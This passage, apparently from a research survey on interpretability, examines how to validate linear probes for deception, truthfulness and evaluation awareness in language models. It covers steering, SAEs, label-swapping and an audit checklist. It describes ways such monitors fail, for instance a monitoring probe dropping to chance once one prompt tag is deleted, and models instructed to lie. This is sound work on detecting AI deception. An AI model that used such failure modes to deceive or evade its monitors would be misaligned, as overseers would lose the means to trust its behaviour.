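Jayabahu compared the ally-fitted direction with the mixed-fitted one, which ranked the true bit perfectly on rival trials where the ally-fitted probe inverted it. If a better readout predicted a larger intervention effect, the mixed-fitted direction should have had the larger effect. The table gives the rate of truthful answers to rivals at a positive dose minus the rate at the matching negative dose, on trials where the bit was 1.

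| Model and layer | Dose | Mixed-fitted | Ally-fitted |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma-2-9B, instructed, layer 24 | 0.46 | 0.427 | 0.984 |
| Gemma-2-9B, instructed, layer 32 | 0.34 | 0.125 | 0.452 |
| Qwen2.5-14B, reward-trained, layer 32 | 0.27 | 0.000 | 0.036 |
| Gemma-2-9B, inferred bit, layer 32 | 0.35 | −0.004 | 0.037 |

The ally-fitted direction had the larger effect in every row, though the differences in the last two rows are small. Across all doses on the instructed Gemma at layer 32, the truthful rate ranged from 0.161 to 0.929 with the ally-fitted direction and from 0.365 to 0.524 with the mixed-fitted direction. At layers 8 and 16, where the two directions were almost identical (cosines of 0.996 and 0.986), their effects were similar.

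One explanation is that the ally-fitted direction contains more of the upcoming answer, which is closer to the output than the bit is. The experiment can't confirm this because of the answer-bias problem. The instructed Gemma also lied to every rival at almost every dose when the bit was 0, so a change could appear only in trials where the bit was 1.

Ying and colleagues found a similar split between general and specific truth directions in Llama-3.1-8B. They used 1,024 factual questions and paired each right answer with a wrong one of the same type, such as another person's name. For each question they measured how much steering changed

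log P(right answer) − log P(wrong answer)

The wrong answers came from other questions in the set, so a fixed preference for "Yes" or for a particular letter couldn't produce the result.

Steering along the 14 domain-specific directions raised this difference by 0.05 on average, and steering along the domain-general direction lowered it by 0.07. These shifts change the ratio between the two probabilities by about +5% and −7%. The effects were larger, about +0.10 and −0.11, on questions where the model was already most confident in the right answer. Steering did very little where the model initially favoured the wrong answer, so the specific directions mostly strengthened answers that were already right.

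The general direction made both answers more probable, but it increased the wrong answer's probability more. Ying and colleagues suggest that this direction mixes factual truth with sycophancy, which the factual questions don't test. The direction specific to sycophancy lowered the score even further.

These results provide less evidence about sign than about strength. Ying and colleagues report only one value of α, −2, which subtracts each direction. If the positive end means "true", subtracting the direction should have made the answers worse, so the gains fit the name only if the positive end means "false". Testing α = +2 would show whether the effect reverses, and testing random directions of the same length would show whether changes of 0.05 or 0.07 are unusual.

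### Interventions that change nothing

If steering with a vector leaves the output unchanged, that vector had no visible effect at the chosen layer and doses, but the model may still use the information. In Jayabahu's test at layer 40 of Gemma's 42 layers, both directions had almost no effect, although the ally-fitted one had controlled the answer at layer 24.

Raising the dose until an intervention has an effect can be misleading. On the reward-trained Qwen, the mixed-fitted direction raised the truthful rate from 0 to 0.569 when the bit was 1, but only at a dose of 2.18. At that dose, the added vector was more than twice as long as a typical activation, so the result is weak evidence about how the model normally works.

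Removing a direction has a similar problem, because the model may hold the same information elsewhere. Jayabahu removed the mixed-fitted direction from the reward-trained Gemma's activations at layer 32, and the model's behaviour didn't change. But a new probe could still recover the bit with an AUROC of 1.000, so the experiment couldn't show whether the model used that information.

Removing up to eight dimensions also left behaviour almost unchanged. Probes fitted afterwards scored as low as 0.591 at layer 32, slightly above the chance threshold of about 0.58 set by probes fitted to shuffled labels. At layer 24 they still scored at least 0.913. The bit remained at least partly readable after every removal, so the unchanged behaviour isn't evidence that the model makes no use of it.

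Replacing the whole activation with one from another trial, a method called activation patching, did flip the answers, so something at that position affects the reply. But patching changes the bit, the role, the prescribed answer and everything else in the activation at once, so it can't show which of them the model used.

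## What the negative end means, in probes and in other readouts

A deception probe is fitted only to separate two sets of examples, so a low score means that the input resembles the negative examples. These examples, known as the contrast class, might be honest answers, but they might also be neutral text or answers to a different prompt, in which case a low score doesn't necessarily mean "honest".

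Suppose two entries of an activation matter. The first is positive when the model intends to deceive and negative when it intends to be honest. The second is 1 if the prompt mentions honesty or deception, and 0 otherwise. Two researchers fit difference-of-means probes to the same deceptive examples, but one uses honest answers as negatives and the other uses neutral text.

| Text | Average activation | Score with honest negatives, w = (1.5, 0) | Score with neutral negatives, w = (1, 1) |
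|---|---|---|---|
| Instruction to deceive | (1, 1) | 1.5 | 2 |
| Instruction to be honest | (−0.5, 1) | −0.75 | 0.5 |
| Neutral | (0, 0) | 0 | 0 |

Both probes score deceptive text highest. However, the probe with neutral negatives also detects that the prompt is about honesty, so it scores honest answers above neutral text. A low score on this probe means that the text has nothing to do with honesty.

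In the main dataset Kumar used, the honest and deceptive examples have different system prompts. In all four models, probes reached an AUROC above 0.98 within the first 15 to 20% of layers, which may partly reflect the prompt. Kumar therefore excluded the first 30% of layers when choosing the best one. Even at the chosen layers, the probes tracked the instruction rather than the answer, so a score at the low end means the model had been instructed to be honest.

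The two ends could also stand for something unrelated to honesty, such as how unsure the model is about the next token. Kumar measured this uncertainty with entropy, which is higher when a model spreads its probability over more tokens. A probe that really detected entropy should have had a correlation with it above 0.8. Across 12 combinations of model and dataset, the strongest correlation was −0.454, and the sign varied. On MASK, it was negative for three of the models and positive for the 12B model. Removing the entropy-related part of the signal lowered the AUROC by at most 0.004.

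### Does deception have an opposite?

Kumar also planned to test the hypothesis that deception has no meaningful opposite. Under this hypothesis, deceptive directions form a cone, meaning that combining two of them gives another deceptive direction, but reversing one gives a direction with no particular meaning. Subtracting a deception direction would then not produce honesty.

Kumar proposed two tests. The first, the Rayleigh test, scales a set of vectors to length 1 and averages them. The average is long if the vectors lie in a narrow cone and close to zero if they point in all directions. The second uses non-negative matrix factorisation, which rebuilds data by adding parts, never subtracting them. If it rebuilds the data as well as PCA, which can also subtract, the negative ends of the parts are probably unnecessary for describing the data.

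Kumar reports no results for either test and calls the hypothesis inconclusive, because a preliminary check found no structure to test. Kumar subtracted honest activations from deceptive ones, ran PCA on the differences, and compared the components with those from 1,000 copies of the data with randomly flipped signs. No component of the real data had more variance than the 95th percentile of the flipped copies.

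But this check could hardly have found anything. PCA gets its components from the sum of vvᵀ over the difference vectors v, and flipping a sign changes nothing:

(−v)(−v)ᵀ = vvᵀ

The null result is no evidence that deception lacks structure, because the real components should come out about equal to the flipped ones or smaller, whether or not PCA subtracts the average first. Without that subtraction, the real and flipped data have identical components. Subtracting the average removes more from the real data, because the flipped vectors already average to about zero. The published ratios of the real first component to the flipped one fit this, ranging from 0.798 to 1.000.

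A significant Rayleigh test wouldn't have settled the question either. If a model represents size on a scale from small to large, the differences between large and small objects all point the same way, but the opposite of "large" still has a clear meaning. A better test would measure honest and deceptive activations relative to those on neutral text. The scale has two meaningful ends if honest text lies on the opposite side of neutral from deceptive text, and only one if honest and neutral text coincide.

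### Principal components

The sign of a principal component is arbitrary for the same reason that flipping signs didn't change Kumar's data. A component is a unit vector v with Σv = λv, where Σ is the covariance matrix and λ is the variance along v. For the opposite vector,

Σ(−v) = −Σv = λ(−v)

(−v)ᵀΣ(−v) = vᵀΣv = λ

so −v is a component with exactly the same variance. Software has to return one of the two. Current versions of scikit-learn make the entry with the largest absolute weight positive, so that the same data always give the same answer.

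This rule of making the entry with the largest absolute value positive is unrelated to any concept, and it can create a false reversal. Suppose the component is (0.71, −0.70), and adding a few examples moves it to (0.70, −0.71). The line has barely changed, but the second entry now has the largest absolute value, so the software returns (−0.70, 0.71). Anyone comparing components across datasets should first reverse those that have a negative dot product with a chosen reference.

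### Sparse autoencoders

A sparse autoencoder (SAE) learns a large dictionary of directions and rebuilds each activation as a weighted sum of a few of them:

x̂ = z₁d₁ + z₂d₂ + … + b

The weights z in a sparse autoencoder (SAE) are its latents, and researchers name each latent after the texts that make it large. The architecture of a standard SAE fixes the sign of its latents. *AbsTopK* (Zhu, Khalili and Zhu, 2025) points out that the three common ways of keeping most latents at zero (ReLU, JumpReLU and TopK) all rule out negative values.

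A latent of zero can therefore mean either that the opposite concept is present or that neither is. A latent for "male" would be zero on a sentence about a woman and on one about a volcano. To represent "female", the SAE needs another latent, with a direction roughly opposite to the first. Since the SAE never uses a direction with a negative weight, its training gives no evidence about what subtracting the "male" direction would do to the model.

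Latents that are active on a large share of the data often come in pairs with nearly opposite directions. *Dense SAE Latents Are Features, Not Bugs* (2025) scores a pair by multiplying two cosines, one between the weights that detect each latent and one between their dictionary directions. Most latents that are active more than 30% of the time have a partner with a score above 0.9. The score alone can't identify opposites, because near-duplicates with cosines of 0.95 and 0.96 score 0.91, the same as opposites with cosines of −0.95 and −0.96. But the paper also found many pairs with nearly opposite dictionary directions.

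*How Optimality Structures Sparse Dictionaries* (2026) derives when this split should happen. If the penalty on active latents is small, the best SAE has one latent for a variable that is active less than half the time and an opposed pair for one that is active more often. Simulations confirmed the threshold. The number of latents for a concept may therefore depend on how often it is active, so an opposed pair needn't mean that the model has two separate concepts.

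Zhu and colleagues propose AbsTopK, a variant of TopK that allows negative latents. It keeps the k values furthest from zero, with their signs. Given the values 3, −4, 1 and 0.5 and k = 2, TopK keeps 3 and 1, while AbsTopK keeps 3 and −4. In one example, a single latent was positive for "man" and negative for "woman" in otherwise identical sentences.

Zhu and colleagues report that AbsTopK rebuilt activations more accurately than TopK and JumpReLU at most settings, in tests on four language models. Nelson, Karaletsos and Locatello (2026) later found the opposite on real activations, in *Toward Identifiable Sparse Autoencoders*. On Pythia-160M, they measured an error of 0.177 for AbsTopK and 0.166 for TopK. They suggest that differences in training may explain the disagreement.

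The two papers also disagree about a test that sets latents to zero to remove a spurious correlation from a classifier. Zhu and colleagues found a marked advantage for AbsTopK, but Nelson and colleagues measured 0.330 for AbsTopK and 0.381 for TopK. They note that the test may favour TopK, because zero clearly means "absent" for a TopK latent. For an AbsTopK latent that runs from "woman" to "man", zero is the middle of the scale.

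AbsTopK made the dictionary more stable. When Nelson and colleagues trained pairs of SAEs on the same Pythia activations, the average absolute cosine between matched directions was 0.873 for AbsTopK and 0.813 for TopK. They took absolute values because negative latents make the sign arbitrary again. Since (−z)(−d) = zd, one training run could put "man" at the positive end of a latent and the next "woman", with no difference in accuracy. AbsTopK can represent a concept and its opposite in one latent, but researchers have to look at examples from both ends before naming either.

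### Concept activation vectors

A concept activation vector is the direction of a linear classifier that separates examples of a concept, such as pictures of stripes, from random examples. Kim, Wattenberg and colleagues introduced it in *Interpretability Beyond Feature Attribution* (2018) to measure how a concept affects an image classifier's score for a class, such as "zebra". If f(h) is the zebra score for an activation h, the directional derivative along the concept's direction v is

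S = lim (ε → 0) [f(h + εv) − f(h)]/ε = ∇f(h)·v

S is positive if a tiny step towards "stripes" raises the zebra score. The usual summary is the share of zebra pictures with a positive S. The concept labels fix the sign of v, and reversing v changes the share from a to 1 − a, as long as S isn't exactly zero for any picture.

A share below one half means that a tiny step towards stripes lowers the zebra score for most of the pictures. The pictures may still contain stripes. The average effect can still be positive, because the share depends only on the signs of the derivatives. For example, derivatives of −0.1, −0.1, −0.1 and 5 give a share of 0.25 but an average of about +1.2.

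Extreme shares can also be misleading. If the layers after h are linear, the gradient is the same for every picture, so S has the same sign for all of them. Any direction, even a random one, then gets a share of 0 or 1 unless it is exactly perpendicular to the gradient. Kim and colleagues guard against accidental results by refitting the vector many times with different random examples and testing whether the shares differ consistently from 0.5.

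### Direct logit attribution

Direct logit attribution divides a model's output among its components. The final residual stream is the sum of what the components write to it. To get a token's logit, the model normalises this sum and takes its dot product with a vector u for that token. If we hold the normalisation fixed, a component that writes c contributes u·c, up to a common scale. This contribution is negative if c points away from u.

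A negative contribution to one token's logit doesn't necessarily make that token less likely. Adding the same number to every logit leaves all the probabilities unchanged, so only differences between logits affect them. If a component lowers the logit of "Mary" by 1 and that of "John" by 3, "Mary" becomes more likely relative to "John". Researchers therefore often report the difference, (u_Mary − u_John)·c, which is +2 here. Its sign depends on which name they subtract.

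The best-known negative components are the negative name-mover heads that Wang, Variengien and colleagues found in GPT-2 small (*Interpretability in the Wild*, 2022). The researchers gave the model sentences like "When Mary and John went to the store, John gave a drink to", which should end with "Mary". Some attention heads (components that move information between tokens), which they called name-mover heads, attended to "Mary" and raised its logit. The negative name-mover heads also attended to "Mary" but lowered its logit.

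It would be easy to conclude that these heads make the model worse. But Wang and colleagues suggested that they might hedge against confident mistakes. For instance, suppose that copying an earlier name is right 70% of the time and that the other heads give the copied name a probability of 0.95. The average loss, measured as the negative log of the probability given to the right answer, is

−0.7 ln 0.95 − 0.3 ln 0.05 ≈ 0.93

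If a negative head lowers the probability to 0.7, the loss falls to

−0.7 ln 0.7 − 0.3 ln 0.3 ≈ 0.61

The head lowers the correct answer in 70% of cases and still improves the model's predictions overall.

In *Copy Suppression*, McDougall, Conmy and colleagues (2023) examined one of these heads on ordinary text and found that it mainly lowers the logits of tokens that earlier layers already predict and that have appeared earlier in the text. After "All's fair in love and", it lowers "love", which would be a mistake. In the sentences about Mary and John, the repeated token is the right answer, so the same operation lowers the correct logit and gives the head a negative sign. That sign shows the head's effect on one logit in one kind of sentence, and the head's function became clear only from other text.

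### Asking twice with the labels swapped

Researchers can also read a model's verdict by comparing the probabilities of two answer labels. For example, they might tell the model to answer "A" if a solution is correct and "B" if it isn't. The prompt determines which sign means "correct", but a general preference for "A" would look like a belief that solutions are correct.

Zhu and Zhang (2026), in *Clean Engineering, Unstable Measurement*, addressed this by asking every question twice and swapping the meanings of the letters the second time. Their model judged partial solutions to arithmetic problems. For each prompt, they converted the probability of "correct" into log odds, z = ln[r/(1 − r)], where r is the probability of the "correct" letter as a share of the two. With z⁺ for the original labels and z⁻ for the swapped ones, the signal and the mapping bias are

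z_sym = (z⁺ + z⁻)/2

b_map = (z⁺ − z⁻)/2

Suppose the model's log odds of "correct" would be s without label bias, and its bias toward "A" adds β to the log odds of "A". If "A" means "correct" the first time and "incorrect" the second, then z⁺ = s + β and z⁻ = s − β. Their average is s and half their difference is β, so the method separates the two exactly. With z⁺ = 1.2 and z⁻ = 0.4, s is 0.8 and β is 0.4.

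In 136 such pairs, the median bias was 0.25, and its magnitude exceeded 1.39 in 5% of them. The bias varied with correctness, with a median of +0.53 for correct solutions and −0.25 for incorrect ones, so it was not a fixed preference for one letter. By the formulas, the gap between correct and incorrect solutions must have been roughly 2(0.53 + 0.25) ≈ 1.6 wider with the original labels than with the swapped ones. The original labels therefore gave a better readout, and z_sym averages the two readouts. Zhu and Zhang warn that averaging may not remove such interactions completely.

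Swapping the labels also changed how the model ranked solutions to the same problem. The median correlation between the rankings under the two labellings was −0.632 in the original stability test and 0.211 in another comparison, so it isn't clear whether the swap usually reverses rankings or only scrambles them. Averaging didn't make the rankings reliable. In a later run, repeating the measurement typically changed the averaged probability by only 0.007, but the median correlation between repeated rankings was 0.400. In about 84% of the problems, the solutions were all correct or all incorrect, so there was little difference between them to rank.

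Swapped labels matter even more when the model's verdict attaches to the wrong letter. In *When Do Internal Probes Beat Reading the Answer?*, Villuri, Shaik and Doboli (2026) asked models whether a conclusion follows from its premises. Half of the 1,200 conclusions did. Qwen3-0.6B answered "YES" every time, so its accuracy was 50%. Its "YES" logit was always higher than its "NO" logit, but the difference was generally larger for valid conclusions, with an AUROC of 0.887. Choosing a new threshold for that difference raised the accuracy to 81%.

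The failure was different when the answers were arbitrary letters, "B" for a valid conclusion and "A" for an invalid one. With one order of the options, the logit difference of the 4B model had an AUROC of 0.03. Changing the threshold couldn't help, and accuracy stayed around 50%. Villuri and colleagues conclude that the model's verdict was intact and only its link to the letters had reversed. They report no probe scores for this condition, but the AUROC supports their conclusion. Flipping the sign of the logit difference raises it to 0.97, close to the 0.979 that the same model reached with "YES" and "NO", so the logits still separated valid from invalid conclusions almost perfectly.

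The reason the link reversed is less clear. The model may have defaulted to "A" for "valid" despite the instruction, or it may have applied the instruction in reverse. Asking again with "A" for valid and "B" for invalid would distinguish these explanations. If the model always uses "A" for "valid", its verdict has the right sign with the new labels and the wrong sign with the old ones. Then z⁺ = s and z⁻ = −s, so z_sym is 0 and the whole verdict ends up in b_map, where it looks like bias. If the model reverses both instructions, z⁺ and z⁻ are both −s, so z_sym is −s and its AUROC stays far below 0.5.

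## Which tests justify naming the positive end

Calling the positive end of a probe "deceptive" is a prediction that deceptive text will score higher than honest text on data the probe hasn't seen. The table lists nine checks that help test this prediction, ordered roughly from least to most work so that you can catch a coding mistake before building a new dataset.

| Check | What it can exclude | What it leaves open |
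|---|---|---|
| 1. Write down the sign and the expected result | A sign chosen to suit the test data | Whether the prediction is right |
| 2. Report the signed AUROC with an interval, and the reversed value separately | Sampling noise | Why a ranking reversed |
| 3. Check the label coding | Swapped labels and sign bugs | What the probe tracks |
| 4. Permute the labels and try random directions | A score that almost any direction would reach | Which of several correlated labels the probe tracks |
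| 5. Fit classifiers to the text and the input embeddings | If they fail, an explanation from wording alone | If they succeed, whether the probe relies on wording too |
| 6. Plot every layer | A result from one lucky layer | What the direction means at any layer |
| 7. Test cases where candidate labels disagree | The rival labels in the test | Rivals nobody thought of |
| 8. Compare frozen and refitted probes | The claim that a low score means lost information | Whether the model uses the information |
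| 9. Steer with both signs | A direction with no effect on behaviour at the tested doses | Whether the effect deserves the concept's name |

### Before and during the first test

A written prediction should specify the sign, the layer, the token and the score that would count as failure. *A Probe Direction Is a Property of Its Prompt* (Noël, 2026) shows what can happen otherwise. The paper tests whether the prompts used to build a probe for evaluation awareness, a model's recognition that it is being tested, determine if the probe's score rises or falls with model size. One analysis required the sign of this trend to agree across two halves of the test data at least 75% of the time, but it agreed 70% of the time. Noël then changed the rule to cover only the quarter of prompts with the steepest trends, where agreement was 97.8%, and the analysis passed. The paper discloses this change and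 now relies on another figure, judged by that figure's original threshold.

A score below 0.5 needs explaining only if its interval excludes 0.5. In *Diagnosing Correctness Probes under Self-Judgement Confounding*, Lu (2026) fitted directions for whether a model's answer is correct. In OLMo-3-7B, the direction from mathematics questions scored 0.167 on film questions, with a 95% interval of 0.119 to 0.243. The direction from film questions scored 0.441 on mathematics questions, but its interval of 0.379 to 0.511 includes 0.5. Reversing the mathematics direction gives a score of 0.833 on film questions, with an interval of 0.757 to 0.881. The reversed score belongs on a separate line because a researcher needs labels from the new data to know that reversal helps.

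A researcher can check the label coding, as Zhou and Wang did for their image detectors, but needs to check the prompts too. During Noël's project, a change in line endings in a prompt file altered the tokens and reversed the sign of a main result.

### Control tasks and selectivity

The permutation checks descend from control tasks, which Hewitt and Liang (2019) introduced in *Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks*. They fitted probes to detect parts of speech from the activations of ELMo, an early language model. A probe might do this by memorising a tag for each word, so they built a second task that only memorisation can solve. They gave every word in the vocabulary a random tag and kept that tag wherever the word occurred. "Run" might be an adverb in every sentence, for example. They then defined

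selectivity = accuracy on the real task − accuracy on the control task

A linear probe scored 97.2% on the real tags and 71.2% on the random ones, for a selectivity of 26.0 points. A small neural network scored 97.3% and 92.8%, for a selectivity of 4.5 points. The network's accuracy is weaker evidence about ELMo, because the network could learn almost any tagging.

The survey *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026) overstates what high selectivity shows about a yes/no concept in taking it to mean that the representation genuinely encodes the target property. Swapping the two labels reverses the fitted probe but doesn't change either of the accuracies that selectivity compares, so selectivity can't determine the sign. It also can't distinguish a truth probe from an obedience probe when the truth and obedience labels agree on every example, because both probes then have the same selectivity.

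The control also has problems. *Probing via Prompting* (2022) found that control accuracy dropped substantially when the model had random weights, so this accuracy depends on the representation as well as the probe. *Information-Theoretic Probing for Linguistic Structure* (2020) objects that random tags can produce a fairly trivial task that doesn't resemble natural language.

A control that scores below chance also inflates selectivity. With two equally common classes, a guessing control scores 50%, so selectivity should not exceed 50 points. *A probe at layer 0 is a lie detector for your experiment* (Leung, 2026) reports a selectivity of 73 points for a sentiment probe at one layer of Gemma 3 1B, so the control with shuffled labels must have scored 27% or less. Averaging the control over many shuffles makes a score that low less likely.

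### Permuted labels and random directions

For a transferred probe, the equivalent control is to shuffle the labels of the fitting data, refit the probe and score it on the real test set, a few hundred times over. If the fitting data come in pairs, the shuffle should keep the pairs together. Noël tested a published probe built from 204 questions, each with two opposite answers, by computing

d = (1/n) Σ sᵢ(aᵢ − bᵢ)

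where aᵢ and bᵢ are the activations for the two answers to question i, and sᵢ is +1 or −1 at random. With every sᵢ at +1, this is the original probe.

The published score was the largest |AUROC − 0.5| at any layer. It discards the sign, since AUROCs of 0.31 and 0.69 both score 0.19. For Qwen2.5-7B, the published score was 0.190, but directions from shuffled labels averaged 0.220 or 0.203, depending on which of two prompt formats in the released code Noël used. Across four models and both formats, the shuffled-label scores were 70 to 116% of the published ones. One model scored two standard deviations above its control under one format and two others did under the other, but none did under both.

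Noël also tried random directions, with a correlation of 0.89 between neighbouring layers to match the real probe directions. Noël's probes scored below the random directions in six of seven models, but below the shuffled-label directions in only three. The random directions change more between distant layers, which gives them more chances to reach a high maximum, so Noël treats the shuffled labels as the main control. A researcher who reports only random directions could judge the same probe more harshly.

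### What the text alone can predict

The controls in Noël's test score so high because the two test classes look different. The "testing" examples are multiple-choice questions, and the "deployment" examples are real user requests. A classifier that counts words separated them with an AUROC of 0.993, compared with 0.515 for shuffled labels. The activation probes' success on this test is therefore weak evidence of evaluation awareness, although they may not rely on wording. *Probing Evaluation Awareness of Language Models* (2025) used the same test set to choose the best of 80 layers for each of its probes, which may have favoured layers where such surface differences are easy to detect.

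Editing the text is a more direct test. One researcher's probe for whether a model believes it is being monitored had an AUROC of 1.00. Deleting a single tag from the prompt lowered it to 0.50, while deleting a random span of the same length barely changed it.

An input-embedding baseline fits the probe at layer 0, to the input tokens' vectors before any layer has processed them. Leung's sentiment probe was already 100% accurate there, even though the test adjectives did not appear in the fitting data. Words like "glorious" and "wonderful" have similar vectors, so the model didn't need to compute anything. Leung then added negation, so that "not terrible" counted as positive and "not wonderful" as negative. Accuracy was 50% at layer 0 and reached 100% by layer 8, so this probe detects something that the model has to compute from several words. That still doesn't confirm the name given to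 the positive end, because a probe that seems to detect truth can instead be detecting the association between a city and its country, which also depends on several words.

Plotting every layer also guards against choosing one that scored well by chance. When Noël resampled the test items, the position of the best layer typically varied over 26% of the model's depth, and over as much as 83%. Lu avoided choosing a best layer by averaging over layers between 40 and 80% of the model's depth. If the AUROC crosses 0.5 between layers, as it does for negated sentences, the concept's name applies to the positive end only within a stated range of layers.

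### One concept, 36 prompts

A probe's direction can also come from the researcher's wording. Noël wrote six ways to tell a model that it is under evaluation and six ways to tell it that it is in ordinary use, and combined them into 36 pairs around identical tasks. Each pair produced a direction that a researcher could reasonably call "evaluation awareness".

Two directions from the same pair, fitted on different tasks, had a cosine of 0.9995. Directions from different pairs had an average cosine of 0.3749, an angle of about 68 degrees. The ordinary cosine weights all dimensions equally, so some of this difference may lie in dimensions where activations hardly vary, but the scores changed as well. Across four sizes of Qwen2.5, the correlation between the score and the logarithm of model size ranged from −0.988 to +0.939 depending on the pair, and was positive for 21 pairs and negative for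 15. Two published studies that disagree about whether the score rises with size both report correlations inside this range.

Correlations over only four models are unstable. Noël found that the slopes for each pair were largely the same on separate halves of the test items, with a corrected correlation of 0.874. But both halves used the same four models, so this doesn't show that the slopes would hold for other models. Better evidence comes from six sizes of Qwen3 and four of OLMo-2, where the choice of prompts again produced both signs. Noël estimates that a fair comparison between models needs about nine prompt pairs, and many more under less generous assumptions. Researchers who name a direction should therefore build it from several wordings and report the score of each.

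### A deception probe that scores 0.2

Suppose a deception probe scores 0.2 on new data. The positives are false statements from a model told to lie, and the negatives are true statements from a model told to be honest. Falsehood and the instruction to lie always occur together, so the score can't show which of them the probe responds to. Adding true statements from a model told to lie and false statements from a model told to be honest separates the two. The average scores below are invented for illustration, and the scores in each cell are Gaussian with a standard deviation of 1.

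| Illustrative average score | Told to be honest | Told to lie |
|---|---|---|
| Statement is true | 1.2 | −0.6 |
| Statement is false | 1.8 | 0.0 |

The original test compares a score of 0.0 with a score of 1.2, for an AUROC of 0.20. Under either instruction, false statements score 0.6 higher than true ones, for an AUROC of 0.66. For the same statement, the instruction to lie lowers the score by 1.8. So the probe ranks false statements above true ones, as expected, though weakly, and the instruction to lie causes the low AUROC in the original test. Reversing the probe would raise that AUROC to 0.80 but lower the other from 0.66 to 0.34.

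Other patterns could produce the same 0.20. These averages are illustrative too.

| Pattern | True, honest | False, honest | True, lie | False, lie | AUROC, false over true: honest / lie |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Falsehood with the wrong sign | 1.2 | 0 | 1.2 | 0 | 0.20 / 0.20 |
| Instruction only | 1.2 | 1.2 | 0 | 0 | 0.50 / 0.50 |
| Ranking reverses under the instruction to lie | 1.2 | 2.4 | 1.2 | 0 | 0.80 / 0.20 |

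The wrong-sign pattern supports a simple reversal. The instruction-only pattern supports aliasing, because the probe tracks a label that agreed with the intended one. The ranking-reversal pattern fits a change in the model's representation, but also a probe that partly tracks disobedience. A statement is disobedient if it is false when the instruction is to be honest, or true when the instruction is to lie. Within each column, falsehood and disobedience are therefore the same label, up to sign, so refitting the probe can't separate the two explanations. A better test is a true answer that ignores a harmless request, such as one about formatting. If the probe scores this answer like the disobedient statements in the table, disobedience is the more likely explanation.

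When the frozen probe scores about 0.5 under the instruction to lie, it helps to fit a new probe in that condition, using factual labels. If the new probe scores well, the information is still present along another direction, which supports the view that no single direction works in both conditions. A single table can't establish that view, because a direction unrelated to the target could produce any of these patterns by chance. An unrelated direction's pattern should change when the researcher repeats the test with other topics and instructions.

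Two published results allow a similar analysis of the "Are you being deceptive?" probe. It scored 0.196 when the ordinary assistant gave the true answers and characters gave the false ones, and 0.655 when characters gave both. If the probe's outputs are Gaussian with equal spread, the false answers were 1.21 standard deviations below the assistant's true answers but 0.56 above the same true answers given in character. The character's prompt alone must then have lowered the output for true answers by about 1.8 standard deviations. So the 0.196 seems to come mostly from the prompt, although neither result includes false answers from the ordinary assistant.

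Filling all four cells can be difficult because models follow instructions to different degrees. Under the deceptive instruction that Long and colleagues used, Mistral-7B still judged 92% of simple affirmative statements correctly, so it would produce few false statements when told to lie. Llama-3.1-8B nearly always gave the wrong answer, so it would produce few true ones. Researchers can write the missing statements into the model's turn, but its activations then reflect text it might not have chosen. Each cell also needs enough examples. An AUROC of 0.66 is less than two standard deviations above chance with 25 examples per cell, but almost four with 100.

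### A real two-by-two design

Lu collected model-generated answers for all four combinations of whether an answer is correct and whether the model, when asked afterwards, judges it correct. The informative cases are correct answers that the model rejects and wrong answers that it endorses. In all eight transfers between mathematics and films, probes fitted only on correctness ranked the wrong answers the model endorsed above the correct answers it rejected, with AUROCs of 0.567 to 0.874. The probes therefore tracked the model's judgment more closely than correctness.

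Lu then separated the influence of correctness from that of endorsement. Averaging over the model's judgements gives a direction for correctness, and averaging over correctness gives one for endorsement. The endorsement direction kept its sign in all eight transfers, while the correctness direction scored between 0.167 and 0.441.

It would be premature to conclude that the correctness direction itself had reversed. Let correct answers add a vector o to the activation and wrong ones subtract it, and let endorsed answers add s and rejected ones subtract it. The correct but rejected answers then average o − s, and the wrong but endorsed ones −o + s. Along the direction o, the gap between them is

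o·2(o − s) = 2(|o|² − o·s)

This gap is negative whenever o·s exceeds |o|². For example, with o = (1, 0) and s = (2, 1), the gap is −2, so even the exact correctness direction ranks these answers backwards. Comparing correct and wrong answers within the endorsed group avoids the problem, because both classes then contain s. In Lu's regression on all four cells, endorsement influenced both scores more than correctness did. This supports Lu's main conclusion that the transferable part of these probes mostly follows the model's judgement.

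### Interventions and the proposed audit

The last check is to steer with both signs and compare the effects with those of random directions of the same length. *From Behavior to Mechanism* (Jalal-Kamali, 2026) found a direction in Llama 3.3 70B that predicted how the model would respond to a set of prompts. Adding it raised the rate of one kind of response from 0% to 86%, and removing it cut the natural rate by more than half. A random direction of the same length had no effect.

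*A necessity check for linear safety probes* argues that a large enough push along a merely correlated direction can change behaviour even if the model doesn't normally use that direction, so it's important to test removing the direction too. The paper's check sorted all 22 test cases correctly, 17 with a causal direction and 5 without. But its threshold lies in a gap between the scores of those same cases, so it needs to be confirmed on new ones.

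In 2026, the researcher whose monitoring probe had detected a prompt tag proposed a general audit for probes. A probe must first outperform classifiers that use only the text. The audit then gives separate verdicts on whether adding the direction produces the behaviour and whether removing it reduces the behaviour, with missing evidence counted against the probe. To check that a good probe could pass, the researcher tested the audit on a known direction for refusing requests. Removing the direction lowered refusals from 79% to 47%, and adding it raised them to 98%. But subtracting it changed refusals by only 18 percentage points, compared with 17 for a perpendicular direction, so the direction did not receive the audit's strongest verdict.

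This strictness is sensible for safety monitors, and testing both signs exposed a weakness that adding the direction alone would have missed. But a misnamed probe can still pass the audit. If a model lies only when instructed to, adding an obedience direction could make it lie more, and removing that direction could make it lie less. The direction would then pass as a cause of deception unless the researcher also tested harmless instructions. The audit also can't detect whether someone chose the probe's layer using the test data, as its author acknowledges.

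Jayabahu makes five recommendations that cover part of this gap:

1. Fit truth probes on both honest and deceptive contexts if labelled examples exist.
2. Report a frozen probe beside the refitted ones.
3. Vary the code in which the model answers.
4. Report how often the model lies separately for each true answer, and compare training methods only on models that behave alike.
5. Choose token positions by their role in the chat format, and report uncertainty.

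Token positions need care because Llama's format inserts more tokens before a reply than Gemma's, so "three tokens before the answer" refers to a different position in each model. The recommendations work well for separating labels, but they don't include text baselines or random directions. They also come from one game with single-token answers, and Jayabahu could not give intervals for the main results because the records lacked exact class counts.

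### When no labelled example exists

Most of these checks require labelled examples of the behaviour, and there may be none for strategic deception. Smith, Chughtai and Nanda (2025), in *Difficulties with Evaluating a Deception Detector for AIs*, argued that researchers lacked examples they could label with confidence. They defined strategic deception as a systematic attempt to cause a false belief to achieve something, so a false statement isn't enough. A dog that whines at the door and then plays in the garden may be trying to mislead its owner, or it may only have learned that whining opens the door. Similarly, a model may deceive by reflex or because it is playing a role. A prompt may also change what the model believes, which would make its false statement sincere.

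Smith and colleagues consider several workarounds, such as taking labels from a model's written reasoning or training models to deceive. They expect each to help but none to be enough alone. Training a model to deceive, for instance, does not establish that it intends to mislead anyone.

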